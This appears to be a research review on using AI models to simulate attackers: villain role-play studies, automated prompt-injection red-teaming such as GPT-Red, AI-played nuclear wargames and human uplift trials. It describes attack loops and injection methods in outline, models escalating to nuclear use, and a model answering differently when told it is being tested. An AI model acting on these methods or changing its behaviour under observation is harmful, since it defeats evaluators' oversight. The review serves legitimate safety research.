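where D is the sum of the severity ratings, M is the worst single rating, and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks four times, with one inconsistency rated 2 and another rated 1, would score 5 − 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 3.9.

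Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Nearly three-quarters of the decline came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. That step matters most for threat evaluation, because a typical fraudster or thief wants money and is probably closer to an egoist than to a villain who sets out to cause harm. The overall gap of 0.59 is consistent across models but not enormous, since under the formula it equals roughly one extra minor inconsistency per character.

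Yi and colleagues also describe how the portrayals went wrong. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to charm her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the encounter into a shouting match with physical threats, while GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, kept it a battle of wits. If simulated attackers also replace patient deception with open aggression, defenders who train against them will prepare for the wrong behavior. The excess force in *VirtualCrime* might have a similar cause, but nobody has tested this.

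The researchers blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and considerate. They note that models did worst with traits such as hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, and that Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, ranked between 10th and 16th out of 18 at playing villains. Neither argument is very strong. Loyal villains lost more points than deceitful ones (an average penalty of 3.74 against 3.54), though safety training is unlikely to suppress loyalty. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 ranked lowest, and the paper doesn't single out either for strict safety training.

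The basic result held when the researchers changed the prompt from third person to first person. Letting models reason before answering did not raise the average score for villains, which went from 2.59 to 2.57. But the study has limits as evidence about attackers. It measures whether dialogue suits a character, and a model that writes clumsy villains might still plan a theft well. Models did all the grading, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, had also assigned the characters to their moral levels. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

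### Is safety training the cause?

The closest replication so far supports the main finding and gives better evidence about its cause. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, January 2026) tested five open models on 211 characters, about half of them immoral. Every model scored worse on immoral characters, both in interviews and in longer scenes with several characters. In the longer scenes, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 44.8 points when most of the characters were moral and 35.6 when most were immoral. The grader was again a model, but human raters found the same pattern.

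Jun and colleagues then compared two versions of one model, OLMo 3.1, from before and after preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people rate more highly. Preference training raised the overall scores of both moral and immoral characters, but it raised the moral characters' scores more, widening the gap from 4.53 to 7.63 points. On the part of the score that measures faithfulness to the profile, moral characters improved slightly (from 15.9 to 16.7) while immoral ones fell by almost half (from 13.4 to 7.0). Comparing two versions of one model is much closer to a causal test than ranking different companies' models. But preference training is not the whole explanation, because the gap existed before it. As Jun and colleagues acknowledge, immoral profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be harder to write.

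They also found that models played famous and newly invented characters about equally well when the profiles were equally detailed, so a little-known gang might be no harder to play than Lazarus if the evaluator knew as much about it. With immoral characters, the portrayal of goals and moral values deteriorated most, while personality traits such as extraversion held up fairly well. This is a problem for threat evaluation, where an attacker's goals matter much more than extraversion.

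Personality prompts can influence what a model does. In *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents*, Newsham and Prince (2025) gave models 500 office to-do lists and had them choose what to do next, with and without an assigned personality. The personalities changed the order of tasks in ways that fitted their traits. Unlike the hacking experiment, this one included runs with no persona, so the difference can be attributed to the prompt. But the tasks were things like answering email and having lunch, and the models had to finish all of them, so a persona could change only the order. The study therefore doesn't show whether a persona would make a model abandon a risky target.

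*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) suggests that if preference training is part of the problem, instructing the model to be selfish does not fix it well. The paper compares base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions of the same models further trained as assistants. Both predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and other repeated games. The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. With a prompt that assigned a selfish persona, the base models still did better in 100 comparisons, and the assistant versions in 6.

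The advantage disappeared when there was no history between the players. Assistant models were better at predicting choices in one-off games, by about four to one, and also did better in the first round of the repeated games. Shapira and colleagues suggest that assistant training pulls predictions towards how people ought to behave. In their view, that works for simple decisions but fails once people start to retaliate or return favours. A network intrusion is more like a repeated game, because attacker and defender react to each other for hours or days. However, the study measured how well models predict people's choices, which is different from acting in a role. (Wargames, where models play governments, are a more direct test of acting.)

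*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) adds that each new generation of base models has modelled human behaviour better than the last. The further training that turns them into assistants makes them worse at this, possibly because training in correct reasoning removes the shortcuts and biases that people rely on. If so, the newest base models may represent human attackers more accurately than earlier ones did, while the assistant versions that evaluators normally use are worse at imitating them.

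Using a helpful-only model may not solve the imitation problem. It will agree to play the thief, but it was still trained as an assistant. None of these studies tested whether it plays the part any better.

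## Do automated red-teamers find what human red-teamers find?

A model that imitates the Lazarus hacking group poorly may still be an excellent red-teamer. But evaluators also use automated attacks to replace some human ones, which only works if the model finds most of the failures people would find. Most of the evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the system act against its user's interests.

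Automated red teaming usually runs as a loop. An evaluator gives the attacking model a goal, and the model proposes an attack. Software runs the attack on the target, often called the defender, and a program or a judge model scores the response. The attacker then revises its attempt based on the result, until it submits a final version or uses up its budget. In an OpenAI test, a model with a fixed number of tries succeeded more often when it could learn from earlier tries than when it made each one independently. In some systems the score also serves as a reward that changes the attacker's weights, so the model starts its next task as a stronger attacker.

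### GPT-Red against human contestants

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, started as GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders improve together. The attacker earned a reward if it made a defender fail without breaking the scenario's rules, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning (training by reward) for OpenAI's recent production models.

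To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a public contest from late 2025. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them against GPT-5.1, and human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed in the three-week contest for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts worked, depending on the model.

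The human contestants may have had a harder task. In most scenarios they had to make the model take a harmful action and also keep its reply to the user from revealing it. Depending on the model, roughly half to three-quarters of the attacks that produced the harmful action failed the second requirement. If OpenAI did not hold GPT-Red to the same standard, the human figure is too low for a fair comparison. But even if three-quarters of the successful attacks were excluded this way, correcting for it would quadruple the human figure to only 52%. People also had less time to attack GPT-5.1, which joined the contest partway through. These differences probably narrow the gap but don't close it.

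A higher success rate doesn't show that GPT-Red found everything the people found. OpenAI cautions that the result does not make GPT-Red "universally better than human red-teamers", because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it missed. But there is some evidence that their findings overlap. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack, and that class had the highest success rate of any strategy Dziemian and colleagues identified among the human contestants. OpenAI also replayed human attacks from the contest on GPT-5.6, which had trained against GPT-Red, and none of them worked. This suggests that GPT-Red's attacks overlap substantially with the human ones, although GPT-5.6 also had other safety training, and a replayed attack cannot adapt to a new target as a person can.

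### Trained and prompted attackers

OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on the same contest scenarios with only a prompt. When it wrote a single attack without seeing how the defender responded, it did about as well as the human red-teamers. It did considerably better when it could test its attacks on the defender, and GPT-Red did better still.

A separate test used ten tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on, each requiring the attacker to get a coding agent to leak data. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 worked in the same scaffold and could carry lessons from one task to the next. Across three runs each, they progressed at a similar rate on the easier tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked.

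An evaluator who only prompts a model to attack can therefore find the easy failures reasonably well but miss the hard ones. If the exercise finds nothing, the evaluator can't tell whether the target is robust or the attacker reached its limit early. Matching human performance is also a weak standard for an automated attacker. GPT-5.5 met that standard with a single attack it hadn't tested, and the same model could do far better after training.

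Few attackers could afford a training run like GPT-Red's, and OpenAI keeps the model internal. But a much smaller run can also help an attacker. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter open model to attack another model, using one graphics processor at a time. Over 24 updates, its first-try success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points across three separate runs. The defender was a small model with fixed weights, so the experiment does not show that a hobbyist could do the same to a leading system. It does mean that a threat model for an attacker with modest computing power should not assume the attacker will only write prompts.

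### Who chooses to automate?

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) offers a larger comparison. It analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. The paper reports that users who tried a challenge eventually solved it in 69.5% of cases with automated approaches and 47.6% with manual ones. Only about 2% of individual attempts worked.

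"Automated" means something different here than in OpenAI's test. The attackers on Crucible were people, some of whom wrote programs to send their attacks. In more than half of the automated cases, the same person also attacked manually. The study therefore compares people who used automation with people who did not. This comparison is useful because a motivated criminal can also write a script.

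Users automated their attacks in only 347 of about 6,600 user-challenge pairs. Mulla and colleagues warn that people are more likely to automate hard challenges, but this does not seem to explain the gap. The manual success rate is still about 48% when each challenge is weighted by how often people automated it.

Differences between the people are a more likely explanation. The typical user made 18 attempts in all, and 41% of users never solved anything. Someone who writes a program probably knows more and cares more than a visitor who types a few messages and leaves. Classifying sessions partly by length adds to the problem. The researchers first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and two language models to sort the rest. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. Part of the "automation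 advantage" therefore comes from persistence, and we can't tell from the study how much a script would have helped the people who didn't write one.

People working by hand were faster when they succeeded, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated attacks. Mulla and colleagues credit human intuition, and they describe a user who solved one challenge by creative rewording on the twelfth try, while an automated session on another challenge needed 614 tries. But they acknowledge that nobody writes a program for a puzzle they can finish in five minutes, so the choice of puzzles may explain some of the gap. The data also only loosely support their view that people suit creative challenges and automation suits methodical ones. On one challenge that they class as systematic exploration, manual solvers took 3.9 minutes and automated ones took 25.8.

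### How hard did the people try?

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a 2025 contest, with a top prize of $8,000, in which people outperformed the automated methods even though the rules set the human participants a stricter test of success. Other comparisons favour automation, and the results are hard to reconcile partly because the term "human red-teamers" covers very different groups.

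| Study | Human attackers | Pay | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 contestants | $40,000 prize pool | About 272,000 attempts |
| Mulla and colleagues | 1,674 users | Free practice site | Median of 18 attempts per user |
| *IH-Challenge* | 127 remote workers | Base pay and shared bounties | 33 to 52 attempts per task, on average |
| *Render Before Reading* | 7 experts | About $20,000 in total | 144 hours |

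The workers in the third row come from *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, to keep obeying its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. It then paid the workers to try to break the original model, the hardened version, and the hardened version with a second model checking its answers. The workers lived across the United States, and their education ranged from a high-school diploma to a doctorate.

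The pay scheme rewarded effort on difficult targets. OpenAI set a bounty for each combination of model and task type, adding $30 for every worker assigned to it, and the workers who succeeded shared the bounty equally. Most combinations had 17 workers, so the usual bounty was $510. The only worker to succeed would get all of it, whereas ten successful workers would get $51 each. This also gave workers a reason to keep their methods to themselves, while criminals often have an incentive to spread theirs because they can sell a method that works.

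| Target | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| Hardened version | 52 | 11.7% |
| Hardened version with monitor | 43 | 7.1% |

People made more attempts on the hardened model than on the original, but fewer when the monitor was present. Some may have decided that the bounty wasn't worth the effort. An automated attacker has no such reason to stop before its budget runs out. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against the hardened model, whose weights stayed fixed, and its success rate started low but kept climbing. They did not give people and the trained attacker equal budgets, so the two results don't show which would do better. They do show that a human success rate applies only to a given amount of effort and payment. A person who stood to gain far more than $510 might have continued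 well beyond 52 attempts.

Human red-teamers vary in skill as much as in pay. The 50 most active contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' study accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the human result mostly reflects a small group of enthusiasts. An average over all contestants is a poor guide to what the best could do, and the best matter most for security because a single successful attacker may be enough.

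In *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026), seven experts spent 144 hours attacking a proposed defence, at nearly $140 an hour. The contest's prizes came to about 15 cents per attempt. Zhang and colleagues also ran two automated attackers. They pooled the successful attacks from every source and tested the defence on all of them, rather than ranking the sources. Pooling is sensible for anyone who wants the toughest test, since each method can find attacks that another misses.

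### Do automated attackers repeat themselves?

In 2024, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* described earlier automated methods that either repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that didn't work. Some systems could also ask only one question at a time. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, from 2025, instead had a model hold a whole conversation with its target, to come closer to what human testers do.

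Training has made automated attackers much more successful, but not automatically more varied. If the only reward is for success, an attacker that has found something that works gains nothing by trying anything else. Tava measured the effect by turning each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating the average distance between attacks written for the same goal. Dividing this by the same figure for the untrained model gives the share of variety that remains:

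retention = average distance after training ÷ average distance before training

A retention of 1 means no change in variety. After 24 updates, the three runs scored 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, so the attacker had lost more than a third of its variety while its success rate rose sharply. Two of the runs first became more varied, peaking at 1.41 and 1.66. The measure covered only 26 goals. Tava also ended the training after seeing that retention had fallen below the study's threshold, which may make the result look somewhat clearer than it is.

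*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found a milder effect. Successful attacks from an untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best trained models. Among the trained models, those that succeeded more often also tended to produce more varied attacks, so an attacker need not give up one for the other. Adding a reward for variety improved both success and variety in some runs, but it made training unstable and ruined others.

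OpenAI had the same problem while developing GPT-Red. An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses helped, because no one approach worked on all of them. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that beat one model did not always beat the others, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders. OpenAI says the finished GPT-Red's attacks are highly varied, but it bases this on reading them and does not compare their variety with that of human contestants' attacks.

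Human red-teamers also repeat themselves. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one contestant, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Prize money encourages people to reuse what works, much as a training reward does for a model. A crowd can still produce varied attacks because different people reuse different ones, whereas copies of the same trained model all reuse the same one. Evaluators may therefore gain more from running several separately trained attackers than from running one for longer.

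### Who sets the task?

In all these studies, somebody else had already chosen the attackers' goals. Each of GPT-Red's training scenarios specified which text it could change and what counted as success. Dziemian and colleagues told contestants the exact action the model had to take, and Crucible's users were looking for a hidden piece of text. The results show how well people and models solve problems set by others. They don't show how well either decides what to attack, which is a large part of an attacker's thinking and perhaps the part where people have the clearest advantage. For example, human testers of the speech feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o discovered that it sometimes imitated the user's voice.

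The wording of the task also affects the outcome. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a model launch 22,500 attacks on five target models. They kept the attacker and its method the same and varied only the instructions, which they adapted from five real exercises. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for switching to a different target model.

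More precise instructions did not reliably make attacks more successful. Overall, 18.3% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named a broad category of harm, 16.1% when they named a subcategory and 17.3% when they named one specific harm. The differences were larger in some cases. On one well-guarded model, the success rate for attacks in the physical harm category fell from 13.9% with the broad category to 5.3% with a specific and severe example. The researchers suggest that the specific request triggered the model's refusals and the vaguer one did not. Someone who tested only the specific request would have thought the model safer than it was.

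Instructions also differ between human and automated exercises. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 of them and found that instructions for people frequently list things not to do, while instructions for models often state that no ethical limits apply. A model may therefore outperform people partly because it has permission to try more. In that respect it is the more realistic attacker, since criminals don't follow rules of engagement either. The study had no human participants, so it does not show whether people respond to wording in the same way. Still, an automated exercise is only as broad as the instructions that someone wrote for it, and a lack of findings may reflect their omissions. (This becomes important when developers cite red teaming as evidence of low risk.)

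Developers have continued to pay human red-teamers since GPT-Red. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* cited both an automated attacker and the recurring public contest. Reflection and other laboratories are also sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on agent software as companies deploy it. OpenAI says it will continue human red teaming too. It has trained GPT-Red less on attacks that use images, unfold over a long conversation or seek forbidden content, so people are likely to add the most in those areas for now.

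## What do wargames played by models say about human opponents?

Red-teamers, human or automated, usually work towards a goal someone else has set. Wargame players decide more for themselves, including how much to risk and when to back down, and the other side reacts. Governments use wargames partly to train officials and partly to study situations for which they have little data. For example, no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so historical records can't show how leaders would behave in one.

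*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes wargames as a way of drawing out human judgment under pressure. Organisers question players afterwards because how and why they made a decision matters more than the decision itself. A chess program, by contrast, searches for good strategies, and it succeeds if it beats everyone, even with moves no person would consider. In a game that studies judgment, misread reports and arguments within the team are what the game is meant to reveal, and a simulated player that avoids human mistakes would remove them.

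### Experts and simulated experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) made the first detailed comparison of expert players with simulated ones. In its scenario, a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, a US aircraft carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels. Teams advised the US president. In the first move, they recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and China was trying either to escalate or to preserve the status quo. The two moves offered 21 possible actions in total.

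The study Lamparth and colleagues published in October 2024 included 107 national security experts, and an extended version includes 214, in 48 teams. Three OpenAI models of the time, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulated the players. A single model wrote the whole discussion of a six-person team, based on the backgrounds of real participants, and then gave the team's decisions.

In the extended version, GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match here means only that the difference was not statistically significant, which is a fairly easy standard to meet with 48 human teams. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three models, had the most matches but made a more serious kind of error. The researchers varied how well the weapon's crew was trained, which had no detectable effect on the choices of the experts, GPT-4 or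 GPT-4o. It did affect GPT-3.5's choices, so an analyst using that model to study crew training would have found an effect that the experts did not show.

The models were not simply more warlike than people. In the first move, all three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also readier to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. Simulated teams that began cautiously were less likely to stay cautious. After de-escalating in the first move, expert teams had a 65% chance of acting aggressively in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. (GPT-4's difference from the experts is within the margin of error.)

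The models also became more aggressive when the researchers asked for longer discussions. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts. An organiser could therefore make the same simulated team look more realistic or more reckless by changing the length of the discussion, which has nothing to do with the crisis.

The discussions were poor. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when firmly instructed to debate. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Describing every team member as a strict pacifist, or every one as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's decisions. This is consistent with the hacking personas, which also behaved much alike. Lamparth and colleagues expect better models to hold better discussions and suggest that a separately trained model for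 each player might respond more to individual traits.

All the players, human and simulated, were on the American side, and China's behaviour came from a script. The experiment therefore shows how well models imitate advisers, but even a perfect match with the human players would not have shown how well they imitate an adversary.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total.

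On every turn, a model first reflected on the situation and on how far it could trust its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of games (20 of 21), at least one side crossed the threshold that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, and 76% of games reached strategic nuclear threats. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. Such a war also broke out twice because the simulation represented accidents by sometimes replacing a model's action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal.

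The 95% figure probably overstates deliberate nuclear use somewhat. It counts every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher levels describe threats or preparations rather than strikes. Accidents, which occurred in 86% of games, could also push an action over the threshold.

The rules favoured escalation too. After each turn, the side that had taken the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to how much more extreme it was, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Threats against the enemy's cities counted in full only after one side had crossed the nuclear threshold. In one scenario, both players were told that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Payne finds the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but it is less puzzling given that conceding usually meant losing territory.

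However, the models did not simply do what the rules rewarded. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold in every game and won six of eight against other models. An evaluator who had seen only the open-ended games might have expected it to hold back under a deadline too.

No humans played Payne's game, so it can't show how much of the escalation is specific to models. Payne compares the results with the historical record, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and suggests that models may lack the fear that has restrained human leaders. But Payne acknowledges that people may have been lucky, and that the taboo might break under pressure nobody has yet faced.

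Other tests have produced much less nuclear use. All five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) escalated in some way, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions about what a state should do in a crisis. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, though nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22%.

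Part of the contrast with Payne is arithmetic. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each time. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the share of games with at least one such choice would be

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%

The scoring rules and the pressure of a long contest may account for much of the rest. Repetition also matters, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. Payne's 21 games covered seven scenarios and several pairings, so many combinations were played only once.

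### Six models and a class of students

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students who had played four crisis simulations in US graduate courses. Each group of students represented a country or organisation and made an economic, a security and a political choice in each round, each from a menu of three to six options. The models received the same briefings and menus.

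| Model | Same choice as students, round 1 | Same choice as students, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 54.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude | 53.3% | 26.2% |
| Mistral | 47.6% | 15.6% |
| ChatGPT | 46.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Grok | 25.4% | 22.5% |

A player choosing at random among three to six options would agree with the students between 17% and 33% of the time. The second-round scores fall almost exactly in that range, so by then the models may have been doing no better than chance.

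Some of the drop occurred because the second-round scores leave out a simulation about a US wildfire, which had only one round and the highest agreement between models and students. Agreement was lowest in a simulation about tensions in the Arctic. This pattern is discouraging for anyone who wants a simulated opponent, because the models came closest to people where the players were mostly cooperating.

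Even the 54% score is hard to judge. The study covers 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second, roughly one for each actor and type of choice. No second group of students played the same roles, so we don't know how often people would have agreed with one another. Students may also choose differently from ministers.

Both models and students chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models justified their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation and seldom reasoned about an adversary. In Payne's games, models from three of the same families wrote constantly about credibility and exploiting weakness. This suggests the design of an exercise affects how a simulated opponent behaves at least as much as the choice of model.

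### Data about models

Panda and Reddie argue that a game played entirely by models produces information about models, not about the people who would fight a war. They consider it a "category error" to call such a game a wargame, because doing so treats the study of human thinking as a search for the best strategy. Some studies, such as *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), do not try to show that models mirror human leaders or states. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, goes further than Panda and Reddie, arguing that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how strange people are, individually and in groups.

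Payne answers that simulation can be a powerful tool if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning. This is reasonable in principle but hard to do for nuclear crises. People hold wargames about them because real cases are so scarce. The calibration would therefore have to rely largely on games with human players, which models could then extend but not replace.

Panda and Reddie also offer an explanation for why models escalate. The classic works of nuclear strategy analyse threats, commitment and resolve, but much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Deterrence also depends on being believed, so states publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and discuss their doubts in private. The published text used to train models therefore contains many more threats than doubts.

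*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides indirect evidence that what people have written may influence how some models play wargames. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. But Sonnet also recommended no launches in French, and five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs whatever the language. The experiment doesn't isolate the influence of human writing from other differences between languages.

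The written record also can't explain why the same kind of simulated player escalates in one game and not in another. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, War on the Rocks, 2026) describes a game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. In the first two versions, the AI players set their own aims and found ways to avoid escalation, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, that side had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear. Coercive texts may still influence how a model tries to win, but the instruction to win made the difference in this game.

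A sentence unrelated to the crisis can also have a large effect. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing, when the prompt began by telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of success was the most influential factor for 17 models without that sentence, but for only eight with it. A model that responds to a wargame as it would to an alignment test may play a more peaceful government than the organisers intended.

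### Can models widen the options?

A model can suggest a move that the players had overlooked even if it doesn't resemble a human opponent. Lamparth and colleagues note that models could let states try out more scenarios, and more ways of avoiding accidental escalation, than is feasible with human players. Panda and Reddie also think models could help people think through an adversary's possible responses. These suggestions only have to be possible, and people can judge how likely they are. Some military organisations are exploring such partnerships. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes an experiment in November 2025 that tested whether human–AI teaming was workable in wargames.

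The evidence that models widen the range of options is modest. In a follow-up test, Jensen and colleagues let their eight models reject the listed answers and propose alternatives, and the models did so in 40 of 136 responses. Most of the proposals combined existing options or attached conditions to them. The arms control questions had offered only cooperation or non-cooperation, and all 14 alternatives proposed for those questions were forms of conditional cooperation. This was a real omission from the experts' list, though spotting it didn't require much imagination.

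Models can also leave options out. Payne's players never chose a concession in roughly 650 choices, though concessions were on the list. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, counts "failure of strategic imagination" among the dangers of wargames run by models, and argues that none should inform policy without a safety case that others can audit. A model's suggestions can add to a human list, but planners shouldn't assume they cover everything an adversary could do.

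### From governments to criminals

State crises are a poor guide to how often criminals would escalate. A government in a nuclear crisis faces a known rival, worries about its reputation for resolve and usually can't walk away, but a fraudster can drop a victim who becomes suspicious and try someone else. The closest criminal parallel is probably extortion, where the attacker needs the victim to believe a threat. State-linked hackers are also a partial exception, because the governments behind them may fear retaliation.

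Models also learn about states and criminals from different kinds of writing. Strategists have published decades of theory about how states should threaten one another, whereas criminals have good reason not to publish their plans. Much of a model's training text about crime was probably written by investigators, journalists and novelists. That could bias a simulated criminal, though not necessarily towards escalation, and none of these wargame studies tests for such a bias.

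The influence of goals and rules is more likely to carry over. An evaluator who tells a simulated thief to succeed no matter what, with no penalty for arrest and no option to give up, determines much of the thief's aggression. Testing the same model with different goals, penalties and options for giving up would show how much of its behaviour comes from the set-up.

Individual character may matter even more for a lone attacker than for a government, because someone acting alone may have no colleagues to restrain them. If a simulation produces the same decisions for a pacifist and a sociopath, it can't help an evaluator judge which lone individuals would attack or how far they would go. Lamparth and colleagues found this insensitivity in models from 2024 and earlier, and only for whole teams, so evaluators would need to repeat the test with current models playing individuals.

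## What do trials with human participants show that model-only tests miss?

In many of the cases that worry developers, a person would carry out the attack and use a model for help. That person has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and keep going after failures. Trials with human participants measure how well people do these things, which a model-only test leaves out because the simulated attacker does everything itself.

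### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers either to a group that can use AI models and the internet or to a control group that has only the internet. People who choose to use a tool tend to differ from people who don't, which was the weakness of the Crucible comparison between automated and manual attackers. Random assignment spreads talent and experience about evenly between groups of reasonable size, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

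Keeping the control group free of AI is hard. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials. One pointed out that people in an internet-only group can easily cheat by using AI, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug on their own. Researchers also have to block the AI summaries in search results to recreate ordinary search as it used to be.

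Before seeing any data, the researchers choose an endpoint, the result that will count as the trial's main finding. Otherwise they could measure twenty things and report the one that came out well. They also need enough statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Small groups reduce power, and so does a pass-or-fail endpoint that hardly anyone passes.

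Some early trials were very small. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have reported a human uplift trial, which had 8 to 10 people per group. If groups of ten were graded pass or fail, five passes with AI and one without would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07 in a one-sided test). Anthropic's trial graded written plans against a detailed rubric, which yields more information per person, but groups of that size can reliably detect only large effects.

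### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public trial involving physical laboratory work ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a specialist would build a virus from its genetic sequence. They had equipment, materials and goals, but no instructions or teaching. Half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

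The trial's endpoint was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI achieved it, as did five of the 76 without. The full results look better for AI on most individual tasks. Some of these results come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
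| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |

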